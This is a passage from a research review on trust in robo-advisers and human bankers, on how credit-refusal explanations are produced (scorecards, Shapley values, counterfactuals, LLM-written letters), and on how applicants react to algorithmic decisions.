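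On four of the ten loans, the AI and the bankers gave identical recommendations and risk ratings. For these loans, customers' final decisions matched the advice 79.2% of the time when customers knew that a banker and an AI had produced it, and 68.3% when they thought it came from the AI alone. Yang and colleagues then analysed all ten loans, adjusting for differences in the advice, customers' first decisions, their age and other factors. They estimated that the banker's involvement made final decisions 15.5 percentage points more likely to match the advice. The plausible range is wide, roughly 6 to 25 points, because there were so few customers.

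The effect was 21 points for loans with a high risk rating and 9 points for the others, and the second figure could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people want a human most when they feel uncertain. But each estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the difference between them is weak evidence.

### Why the banker made a difference

Customers in the "human only" group, who didn't know that an AI had contributed to the banker's advice, followed it about as often as customers who did know. The estimate was 5 points higher for the "human only" group, a difference that could be due to chance. Customers might reasonably think that a banker and an AI together give better advice than an AI alone, because each can catch the other's mistakes, but if they valued the combination, the "human only" group should have followed the advice less. Because an AI contributed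 to the advice in both groups, the comparison can't show whether bankers working without AI would have persuaded customers equally well.

The field experiment had another weakness. The researchers told both groups who heard about a banker that the banker's commission was designed to serve their financial interests and that the banker had no reason to mislead them, but gave the AI-only group no similar assurance. This assurance may account for some of the 15.5 points, especially since the Swedish clients studied by Holzmeister and colleagues also cared about how their advisers were paid.

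Yang and colleagues ran an online follow-up in July and August 2024 that removed the promise. They recruited 100 German speakers and analysed 87 responses. Everyone saw the same advice on the same ten loans and read that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. The only difference was whether the advice came from an AI or from a banker who had used one. Final decisions matched the advice 71% of the time with the banker and 65% with the AI alone. The adjusted effect was 7 percentage points, less than half the field result. The two estimates are not statistically different, but the smaller one better estimates the effect of a human label on its own.

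Before participants in the follow-up knew who would advise them, they expected on average that a banker would be right 65% of the time, an AI 69%, and a banker using an AI 76%. Adjusting for these expectations hardly changed the effect, which suggests that they did not drive participants' choices. Expectations for bankers alone were also lower than for an AI or a banker using one, which makes it harder to explain the field result by a belief that bankers are more accurate.

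Yang and colleagues instead credit emotional trust, meaning how comfortable and content people feel about relying on an adviser, as distinct from cognitive trust, the belief that the adviser is knowledgeable. A banker's involvement raised emotional trust more among participants who had been unsure of their first decisions than among confident ones, while cognitive trust showed no clear difference of this kind. In their statistical model, emotional trust accounted for about 4 points of extra alignment among the unsure participants and none among the confident ones.

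The experiments show fairly well that expecting more accurate advice was not why customers followed the banker. It is plausible, but much less certain, that they did so because they felt more comfortable with the banker. Averaged over all participants, the banker raised emotional trust by 0.31 points and cognitive trust by 0.34, but neither rise was statistically significant. The researchers also asked about trust after the final decisions, so participants might have reported feeling comfortable with an adviser because they had just followed it.

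### When the advice is wrong

If a human label works by making people comfortable, it should raise acceptance of bad advice as well as good. Suppose the label leads customers to follow 15 more of every 100 loan recommendations, whatever the quality of the advice. If the adviser is right on 70% of loans, about 10 of those extra recommendations are good and 5 are bad. If the adviser is right only half the time, the extra recommendations are split evenly between good and bad. The bank would see the same rise in acceptance in both cases.

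Yang and colleagues warn about this kind of over-reliance, but they don't measure it directly, because they split the loans by risk rating rather than by whether the advice was right. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers agreed completely, the advice was right every time, so the comparison of 79.2% with 68.3% covers only good advice. Across all ten loans, each version of the advice was right on seven. The bankers corrected one of the model's mistakes, on a €30,000 renovation loan, and introduced a new one on a €5,000 loan.

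The paper reports that customers benefited, with payoffs about 45% higher in the group that knew about both the banker and the AI than in the AI-only group. That does not mean 45% more euros, because the figure comes from an analysis of logarithms, which gives great weight to avoiding loans on which the investor lost the whole €100. Across all 130 customers, the average payoff per loan, including the stake, was €115 before they saw the advice and €111 afterwards. For example, both versions of the advice recommended against a loan at 18% interest that would have turned €100 into €231. Ten loans are too few to judge an adviser by, but the figures show that following advice more closely does not necessarily leave customers with more money.

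### What investors knew about the algorithm

Banks often hope that customers will accept a robo-adviser once they understand it. Customers in the AI-only group learned from a fairly long description that the AI was a deep neural network built from more than 800,000 pieces of data, that similar networks recognise faces and translate text, and that this one had identified 70% of the borrowers who defaulted in a test. Customers who heard only about a banker got no accuracy figures, but they followed the advice about as often as those who heard about both the banker and the AI.

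This does not show that explanations are useless, because the description gave no reasons for any particular recommendation. It covered how the researchers had built the model and how well it performed, so a customer could not learn from it why the AI advised against an engineer's loan.

In the experiment by Filiz and colleagues, students were told that the robo-adviser made the best possible choice, but not how its calculations worked. They relied on it for only 40% of decisions. Some may not have believed the promise, and others may have understood it but still preferred to choose for themselves. The Swedish participants read a similar promise, that the algorithm would maximise their expected profit at the level of risk they chose. None of these experiments compared fuller and shorter explanations of the same algorithm, so they don't show how many more customers a bank would win with a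 better explanation.

Letting investors watch an algorithm's decisions may not teach them much about its skill either. In the experiment with student fund managers, investors saw every decision that the manager and the algorithm made, along with the results. They could have judged whether each decision was sensible given what was known at the time, but when they chose between the two for the next round, they responded mainly to good and bad luck.

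The content and presentation of the advice also matter. Filiz and colleagues cite Alemanni and others, who found that people were less willing to follow a robo-adviser when it suggested changing their portfolio, but about as willing to follow it as a human adviser when it suggested leaving the portfolio alone. They also cite Hodge and others, who found that people followed a robo-adviser less closely if it had been given a name. Giving a robo-adviser human features may therefore make people less likely to follow its advice.

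### Clients who stay and clients who leave

Experiments last minutes or weeks, while an investor may use a robo-adviser for years. Records from financial firms cover longer periods, but people who sign up for a robo-adviser differ from those who don't, so a comparison of the two groups may reflect differences in wealth or interest in investing more than any effect of the service.

Lambrecht and colleagues describe two attempts to get round this problem. Bianchi and Brière studied a large French employee savings plan and compared employees who signed up for a robo-adviser with others who had shown interest but did not sign up. The users adjusted their portfolios more often and earned higher returns. Reher and Sokolinski studied a bank that lowered the minimum balance for its robo-advice, after which more middle-class investors joined. This suggests that some people who had not used a robo-adviser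 could not afford one, which is easy to mistake for aversion.

Rossi (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors*, presents research with Greig, Ramadorai and others on why clients leave an American service that combines automated portfolios with human advisers. They used records of 54,744 clients, who on average were 64 years old and had about $758,000. Clients with more than $500,000 were assigned a particular adviser, mainly according to when both were available, so similar clients could get different advisers more or less by chance.

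The researchers divided advisers into those with high and low client retention. They left each client out when classifying that client's adviser, so that the client's own decision to stay or quit would not affect the classification. The two groups of clients were similar, although those with high-retention advisers were about a year younger and slightly less likely to be men.

In months after the stock market rose, clients of low-retention advisers quit at an annual rate of about 4.4%, and clients of high-retention advisers at about 3.4%, or 23% less. After months when the market fell, the annual rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for clients of low-retention advisers but only 0.2 points higher for clients of high-retention advisers. Clients' returns did not depend on which adviser they had.

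Rossi and colleagues explain this with a model in which clients learn about the robo-adviser from its performance. In simplified form, a client leaves when

cost of using the service > w × earlier belief about its quality + (1 − w) × latest performance

The cost includes any dislike of dealing with an algorithm. The weight w is higher for a client who is more certain of her earlier belief. Suppose the cost is 1, the client's earlier belief is 3 and the latest performance is −4. If w is 0.9, the right-hand side is 2.3 and she stays. If w is 0.6, it is 0.2 and she leaves, even though her earlier belief and the performance she saw are the same.

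By their estimates, a good human adviser reduces the ongoing cost by about a fifth and makes clients much more certain of their earlier beliefs, so one bad month matters less. Longer-standing clients reacted less to market falls, as expected if they had already learned how to judge the service.

The records can't show how many clients would have left a fully automated service, because every client in the comparison had a human adviser. They also leave out people who refused to sign up, who may dislike algorithms the most. Staying is not always good for the client. An adviser who calms clients after a market fall may keep them from selling at the worst moment, but the same reassurance could keep them in a poor or expensive service.

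## How an explanation of a credit decision is produced

The investors in these experiments learned little about why an algorithm recommended one choice over another, but lenders explain individual decisions more often. A lender can compare an applicant's points on a scorecard with other people's, use Shapley values to divide her score among the factors behind it, work out what change would have got her approved, or use a model simple enough to read directly. These methods can give different explanations for the same refusal, even if the lender applies each correctly.

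An invented model with three inputs makes the differences easy to check:

log-odds of repayment = 2 − 2 × (credit use) − 0.5 × (missed payments) + 0.05 × (years of history)

Credit use is the share of an applicant's credit limits that she has borrowed. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance of repayment. Suppose an applicant uses 90% of her credit, has missed two payments and has a six-year credit history. She scores 2 − 1.8 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.5, and her chance of repaying is 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or 38%. The lender refuses anyone below 50%, so it refuses her. A real lender would set a much higher threshold, but 50% keeps the arithmetic simple.

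### Reason codes from a points scorecard

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each fact about her and adds them up. Most scorecards use logistic regression, which predicts log-odds from a weighted sum, as the invented model does. Scorecards are still the standard in regulated consumer lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026).

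To build one, the lender sorts each characteristic into bands, such as credit use above 70%. It then calculates what Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe as the traditional weight of evidence for each band:

weight of evidence = ln(share of defaulters in the band / share of non-defaulters in the band)

If the top band contains 30% of the people who defaulted and 10% of those who did not, its weight of evidence is ln(3), or about 1.1. The regression determines how much each characteristic counts, and the lender converts the results into whole-number points, giving riskier bands fewer points.

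To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each characteristic with the average for some group, ranks the shortfalls, and sends the reason codes for the largest. Suppose the average applicant uses 40% of her credit, has missed 0.4 payments and has a ten-year credit history. If one unit of log-odds is worth 40 points, the refused applicant falls short by 40 points on credit use, 32 on missed payments and 8 on history, so credit use ranks first.

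The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes this procedure in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender can compare the applicant with all applicants, or only with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The bureau considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had lived there too briefly.

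Each band in a scorecard always earns the same points, whatever else is in the borrower's file. This makes scorecards easy to explain, but it is also their weakness. Sudjianto and Burakov note that using 85% of available credit has the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with several recent ones.

### Shapley values

More complex models can treat those two files differently, but they have no table of points to consult. Shapley values provide a substitute. The lender starts with a baseline, such as the average applicant, and runs the model on it. It then replaces the baseline's data with the applicant's, one input at a time, and records how far each replacement moves the score. The result may depend on the order, so it repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes. In symbols, the Shapley value of input j is

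φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out j, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

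In the invented model, the average applicant scores 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% chance of repayment. The refused applicant scores 2 units lower. Credit use contributes −2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = −1.0, missed payments contribute −0.5 × (2 − 0.4) = −0.8, and history contributes 0.05 × (6 − 10) = −0.2. These contributions add up to the 2-unit gap, as Shapley values always do, and they match the shortfalls in points.

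The order of replacement makes no difference here because the model only adds its inputs together. It would matter if the lender measured the gap in percentage points. Replacing credit use lowers the chance of repayment by about 20 points if it is done first and about 24 if it is done last.

Order matters more when two facts are harmful only in combination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Whichever of the two combined factors is added second gets all 4 units, so each averages 2 across the possible orders. A notice limited to two reasons would therefore name missed payments and inquiries, although correcting the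 credit use figure alone would remove 4 units, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed this way of choosing reasons in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The calculation needs 64 runs of the model per baseline for six groups of inputs and would need more than a billion for 30 separate inputs, so lenders use shortcuts. The most popular software for this is SHAP, and many researchers call the values themselves "SHAP values".

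### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the lender to approve the loan. The lender decides which inputs may change, then searches for a small change that raises the score to the cut-off. The applicant needs another 0.5 units of log-odds, which she could gain by cutting her credit use from 90% to 65% (2 × 0.25 = 0.5). One missed payment instead of two, or a credit history of 16 years instead of six, would also be enough.

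The lender doesn't need a baseline, but it does need a way to decide which change is smallest, because a quarter of a credit limit, one missed payment and ten years have no common unit. The applicant also can't undo a missed payment, so a lender that wants to give useful advice would tell her to reduce her credit use, which is the easiest of the three to change. This does not mean that credit use was the main reason for the refusal.

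The advice also assumes that nothing else changes. If she paid off her cards with a new loan, her credit use would fall, but a lender's model might count the new loan and the inquiry against her. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) cites a proof by Karimi and colleagues that such advice is guaranteed to work only if the inputs she changes do not affect other inputs. A lender therefore needs to know how changing one part of the applicant's finances would affect the others, and the scoring model doesn't contain that information.

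### Changing the comparison

Shapley values depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with the average approved applicant, who uses 50% of her credit limit, has missed 0.1 payments and has a twelve-year credit history.

| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Contribution | Average approved applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
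| Missed payments | 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.95 |
| Years of history | 6 | 10 | −0.2 | 12 | −0.3 |
| Log-odds | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 1.55 | −2.05 |

Missed payments are now the main reason, although the model and the applicant are the same as before. Both answers are correct, because one explains why she scored below the typical applicant and the other explains why she scored below the typical successful applicant.

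Some baselines are less useful than others. In *Rational Shapley Values*, an applicant called Ruth has a predicted outcome better than the average in the data, so comparing her with everyone could not show what was holding her back. Shanklin and colleagues recommend comparing refused applicants with someone close to the cut-off, because a notice should explain why the lender refused a loan instead of approving it and show the applicant where she fell short. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but its published example uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. The average approved applicant in the table is also well above the pass mark, so she fits neither of the groups in the CFPB comment.

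Even when the baseline is near the cut-off, the choice of comparison applicants can change the main reason given for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and explained a gradient boosting model's refusals in five runs of 400 refused applicants each. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or as the most similar to the applicant according to the model. Switching between the two sets gave 32% of applicants a different main reason. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data did so for only about 7%.

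In the most extreme case where the main reason switched from missed payments to credit use, the applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of her credit. The randomly chosen group also used 53% on average, so credit use explained almost none of the gap, and missed payments contributed 1.87 units. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments, but they used only 27% of their credit. Compared with them, credit use contributed 1.14 units and missed payments 0.61. The records are simulated, so the 32% may not hold for real applicants. But the result shows that two lenders could use the same model, both compare applicants with people who had just passed, and still give different reasons.

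### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods can also disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees were most concerned when explanations had different top factors, ranked them in a different order, or differed on whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction. One interviewee described a bankruptcy that counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

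To measure these concerns, the researchers defined feature agreement as the share of the top k factors that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement as the share that are also in the same position. The two sets of contributions in the table have the same three factors, so their feature agreement is 1. Only history is in the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 1/3. If the notice gave just one reason, both measures would be 0.

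Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including the German Credit data on 1,000 loan applicants. The methods disagreed more on the credit data than on criminal justice records, which had fewer inputs. They also disagreed at least as much when explaining a neural network as when explaining logistic regression. In an online study, people who worked with explanation methods saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

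Four of the six methods measure the slope of the model's output, so they are of little use for the tree-based models common in lending. Lenders do use the other two, SHAP and LIME. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. Applied to the log-odds in the invented model, LIME would find slopes of −2, −0.5 and 0.05 for every applicant. These slopes show how much the score changes when each input changes, whereas Shapley values show how much of a particular gap each input accounts for. The methods therefore disagree partly because they measure different things.

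Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP and LIME on a model trained with public data on 32,581 loan applications. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but the model had only 17 inputs, so two random lists of ten would share about six. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and it could have been due to chance.

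Ordinary programming mistakes can also cause disagreement. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that reading LIME's output from the most obvious place in the software reversed the direction of every factor. An automatic test on a model whose behaviour is already known now guards against this mistake.

### Faithful and persuasive explanations

When two explanations conflict, a lender would want to use the more faithful one, meaning the one that more accurately describes how the model used the applicant's data. Several tests measure faithfulness, but they can disagree too. A sufficiency test keeps only the factors named in the explanation and checks whether the model would still refuse the application. A comprehensiveness test removes those factors and checks how far the model's output moves away from refusal.

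Suppose a model adds 4 units of risk if an applicant has a bankruptcy, a court judgment or both, and 3 more for high credit use. An applicant with all three has a total of 7. One explanation of this total names the bankruptcy, and another names high credit use. If we compare how much risk each factor adds on its own, the bankruptcy is the better explanation, because it adds 4 units and high credit use adds 3. If we instead compare how much the total falls when we remove each factor, high credit use is better. Removing it lowers the total to 4, while removing the bankruptcy leaves the total at 7 because the applicant still has the judgment.

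Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight tests of faithfulness and argue that none is correct for every purpose, because a list of factors is ambiguous. It could mean that the listed facts were enough for a refusal, or that the applicant would have done better without them. A lender has to decide which meaning it intends before it can check whether its notice is true.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a fluent explanation may make people more likely to accept a recommendation, even if the explanation does not give the real basis for the recommendation. A letter that gives low savings as the reason for a refusal sounds reasonable whether or not low savings contributed to the refusal. The applicant can't run the model to check, so she can judge only how plausible the letter is.

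### Letters written by language models

This risk has become more important because some financial firms are experimenting with language models that turn Shapley values into prose for customers' relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers, as *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports. The results depend on the information the language model is given.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on loans made by the American online lender LendingClub between 2007 and 2011. When given the ranking of factors and asked to repeat it as a list, the models made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, writing "months" instead of "years" in the name of an input. When given only the applicant's data, the predicted risk and the outcome of the loan, they identified on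 average between 6% and 23% of the four most important factors. Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would identify 17%. Giving the models two worked examples raised the best result to 52%.

A language model can't work out another model's reasons by looking at the applicant. Writing a letter is also much harder than copying a list of factors, because the letter has to state whether each factor helped or hurt. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested such letters for 100 refused applicants from the German Credit data, which date from the 1970s. They gave five language models each applicant's profile and the three largest Shapley values, then checked the letters against that information.

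| Language model | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Across this dataset and three others on education and employment, 86% of the errors in direction presented a factor that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these plausible falsehoods. In the German data, having no current account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in an applicant's favour. Both sound bad, and GPT-4o mini never described them correctly. It also tended to name the current account as the most important factor, regardless of the Shapley values. The current account was the most important factor less often for women than for men, so the model identified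 the main factor correctly for 65% of women and 90% of men.

The weakest results came from small models, which are cheap enough to run for every application. Pratama and Tseng used an even smaller one, Microsoft's phi-2. In the case they audited, phi-2 described three factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it, even though the prompt listed each factor's direction. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens, and phi-2 is far weaker than current models. But their remedy, checking each letter after it is written, applies to any model. Software can compare every factor and direction in the letter with the Shapley values before the lender sends it.

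Checking that a letter reports the Shapley values accurately covers only the last step in producing an explanation. The letter can pass this check and still give a different main reason than another baseline would have produced. The problem is worse when a language model makes the credit assessment, because there is no formula to compare its stated reasons with. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats such reasons as unverified and checks them against Shapley values calculated from the model's own predictions.

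### Models that people can read

A lender can avoid some of these problems by using a model that needs no separate explanation, such as a scorecard. An additive model is similar but replaces each weight with a curve, so that risk might rise slowly up to 60% credit use and steeply after that. Rule lists and small decision trees also need no separate explanation. In a sample letter in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), an applicant is accepted for a credit card because she has fewer than 0.5 debt collection accounts and fewer than 0.5 late payments in the past two years, which means she has none of either.

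As that letter shows, an exact rule may still be awkward to read. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that rule lists, trees and additive models all become harder to follow as they grow. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), combinations of inputs can also produce patterns that make little financial sense. Even when a model is readable, the main reason for a decision can depend on the baseline, as it did with the invented one-line model, but anyone with the formula can see why.

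The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* uses Lessmann and colleagues' 2015 comparison of 41 methods as its benchmark. In that comparison, models that combine many simpler ones gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC.

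In more recent results, the accuracy gap between opaque and readable models varies with the readable model used. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a general study of explanation methods, reports an AUC of 0.917 for its most accurate opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one. Geng and colleagues found a larger gap on the LendingClub loans. On a measure that focuses on how well a model picks out defaulters, where random guessing would score about 0.14, logistic regression scored 0.27 and a gradient boosting model 0.38. But their logistic regression treated numerical inputs as having straight-line effects, so it is a weak stand-in for a scorecard with well-chosen bands or for an additive model.

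Readable models probably do lose some accuracy in credit scoring. The loss looks small for flexible readable models and larger for rigid ones, though recent comparisons on current loans are scarce. A gain in AUC may also be worth less than it seems, because a lender benefits from a more accurate model only when it changes a decision. The complex model built by Pratama and Tseng improved AUC by 0.014 over the best single model. Compared with a random forest, another opaque model, it identified only six more of the 1,422 defaults in the test data and reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%.

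Some researchers try to keep most of an opaque model's accuracy in a model that is easier to explain. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* proposes training an opaque model only to find out which inputs matter, then building a readable model from those inputs. Hybrid models keep a scorecard and add a more complex component to correct its predictions. The lender can then read most of the score from the points and needs Shapley values or a similar method only to explain the correction.

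## How loan applicants respond to algorithmic decisions and explanations

A refused applicant may be upset because she needed the loan, because an algorithm judged her, or because the lender's explanation made no sense. Surveys of refused applicants can't separate these reasons. Researchers can separate them by comparing refusals with approvals and decisions made by algorithms with those made by people, and by changing the explanation while keeping the decision the same.

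### Approval, refusal and who decided

Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Thumbs Up or Down*, report ten studies of how people react to decisions about themselves. In most of them, participants learned that a company had accepted or rejected their application, for example for a loan or a membership, and that either a person or an algorithm had decided. They then rated the company. These invented ratings out of 10 show why the design is useful:

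| | A person decided | An algorithm decided |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8 | 7 |
| Refused | 4 | 4 |

Here approved applicants rate the company 1 point lower when an algorithm decides than when a loan officer does, while refused applicants rate it the same either way. A bank that heard only from people its algorithm had refused would see an average rating of 4 and might blame the algorithm, although a loan officer's refusals would have led to the same rating.

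Approved applicants thought less well of the company if an algorithm, rather than a person, had approved them, while refused applicants reacted much the same way to either. Yalcin and colleagues attribute this to how people explain success and failure. Applicants can easily take a loan officer's approval as recognition of their merits, but an algorithm seems to have treated them as a set of numbers. After a refusal, people protect their self-esteem by blaming whoever or whatever decided, calling a person biased or complaining that an algorithm ignored what was special about them.

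*How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, a summary of the research in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that most of the managers interviewed or surveyed expected the opposite of these results. They thought customers would mind an algorithm's refusal more than a person's and would not care who had approved them. Telling approved customers that an employee monitored the algorithm did little to improve their ratings. Calling the algorithm "Sam" and making it seem more human did help, although a name had the reverse effect in the robo-adviser research by Hodge and others. When the company did not reveal who had decided, customers reacted as if a person had, so a lender has some incentive not to disclose its use of an algorithm.

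These are ratings of a company, and an approved borrower who thinks slightly less of her lender will probably still take the loan.

### Preferences before the outcome

People who have not yet received a decision often prefer that a human make it. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025, assigning each at random to one of four scenarios. In the mortgage scenario, where a company set a high or low interest rate according to the applicant's risk of default, 72.5% of participants found human decisions acceptable and 46.2% found automated ones acceptable. For health insurance premiums, the shares were 49% and 48%, so the preference for humans does not extend to every financial decision.

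Participants gave reasons that earlier research would predict. Some thought an employee could consider soft information, such as the reason an immigrant or a gig worker has a thin credit history, or signs that an applicant's troubles were over. Others preferred automation because employees have prejudices, bad moods and sales quotas.

Participants also had to choose between accuracy and equal treatment. In the mortgage scenario, 75% preferred options that put accuracy first, and 43% chose the most accurate option even though it strongly favoured one group. Bosri and colleagues found that participants viewed unfair outcomes as failures of accuracy, so some may have expected accurate decisions to be fair. The options were extreme, however, because removing all favouritism made the results highly inaccurate. The hiring version favoured brunettes, which is unlikely to provoke the same reaction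 as favouritism by race.

These preferences are compatible with Yalcin and colleagues' findings. An applicant may want a human to decide because she hopes to explain her circumstances and improve her chances. Once she has been rejected, that advantage is gone, and she may resent the decision equally whether a human or an algorithm made it.

Xu and Qi, in *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, also found that customers preferred human loan officers, whom they considered more humane and trustworthy. Customers accepted the algorithm more readily when its process seemed easier to understand, though they may not have actually understood it better.

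### Explanations and the sense of fairness

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested whether the style of an explanation affects how fair a decision seems. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, froze a bank account, or denied a driver the cheapest insurance. Participants rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and used appropriate factors, and whether the person deserved the outcome.

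The researchers compared four styles of explanation. "Input influence" listed how strongly each fact counted for or against the person, much as Shapley values do. "Sensitivity" showed how each fact would have had to change to alter the decision, like a counterfactual explanation. A case-based explanation described a similar past customer and what had happened to her. A demographic explanation gave statistics for people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

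In an online study, 325 people each saw 12 cases, either with one of four explanation styles throughout or with no explanation. Style made little difference to most ratings. It clearly affected whether people thought the factors were appropriate (p = 0.001), but its effect on whether they thought the loan process was fair was borderline (p = 0.046) and, with so many comparisons, could easily be due to chance. The reported tests appear to compare the four styles with each other, so they don't show whether any explanation was better than none.

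Another 65 people read about one person whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each giving a different kind of explanation. Style now affected how fair the process seemed, how appropriate the factors seemed and, for loans, whether the applicant seemed to deserve the refusal. Case-based explanations did worst, especially compared with sensitivity explanations. Applicants might notice such differences only if they receive explanations from several lenders.

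Interviews with 19 people suggest why case-based explanations did badly. Several participants objected to judging people by what others had done, and a letter about a past customer who defaulted makes it obvious that the lender does this. They were more willing to accept a refusal if the explanation included a realistic alternative, such as borrowing less. One participant dismissed demographic statistics because they gave the applicant nothing to act on.

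People who understood a decision did not necessarily think the outcome was deserved. Ratings of whether the outcome was deserved correlated at 0.69 with ratings of whether the process was fair, but at only 0.36 with ratings of understanding. Every case ended badly for the person and none had a human decision-maker, so the ratings mix dislike of the outcome with dislike of the algorithm. The studies by Yalcin and colleagues could separate the two.

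The evidence on explanation style is mixed. In their FCA research on credit decisions, Belton and others cite an experiment by Dodge and others with 160 participants, in which the type of explanation did influence judgements of fairness.

### Learning that the caller is a machine

Sales calls provide evidence from real purchases. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive calls from chatbots or human workers. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

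A chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot. Telling customers this before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt, ended calls sooner, and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

The drop was smaller among customers who had used AI before and when the company disclosed the chatbot later. Late disclosure helps the seller, but customers then decide without a fact that would have changed many of their decisions. The chatbot was selling to customers rather than judging them, so their reluctance to buy is only indirect evidence of how applicants feel when an algorithm decides.

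Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied debt-collection calls to late borrowers and found AI callers much less effective than humans. Switching to human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. A year later, however, borrowers whom AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those who had spoken only to humans, and they were more likely to miss further payments. The researchers suggest that borrowers may feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

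Some borrowers may nevertheless find a machine easier to deal with. Clajus and Stricker (2026), who work for the debt collection company PAIR Finance, ran an experiment with 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Participants found human contact fairer and more empathetic than contact with a machine, but also felt more stigmatised by it. Trust did not differ between the two.

### Can applicants recognise a wrong decision?

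A fair-sounding explanation may be useless to someone who needs to find a mistake. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, February 2025) used an online experiment for the FCA with 8,860 UK adults to test whether explanations help people find mistakes. It does not give a fieldwork date.

Participants imagined themselves as five credit card applicants. For each applicant, they saw a profile they had to assume was true and a message from the lender giving its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know", and they earned money for each correct judgement. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes.

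Belton and colleagues fitted a simple decision tree to credit records to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Such a tree reaches its prediction through a short series of yes-or-no questions that anyone could follow, so any opacity came from what the lender chose not to reveal.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four explanations:

| Explanation | What the applicant saw |
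|---|---|
| Data overview | All six facts available to the algorithm, their sources and the averages for past applicants, but not which facts it used |
| Factor list | Only the facts the algorithm used, with the importance of each and whether it helped or hurt |
| Combined table | The factor list with sources and averages added |
| Combined table with rule | The combined table and the exact rule behind the decision |

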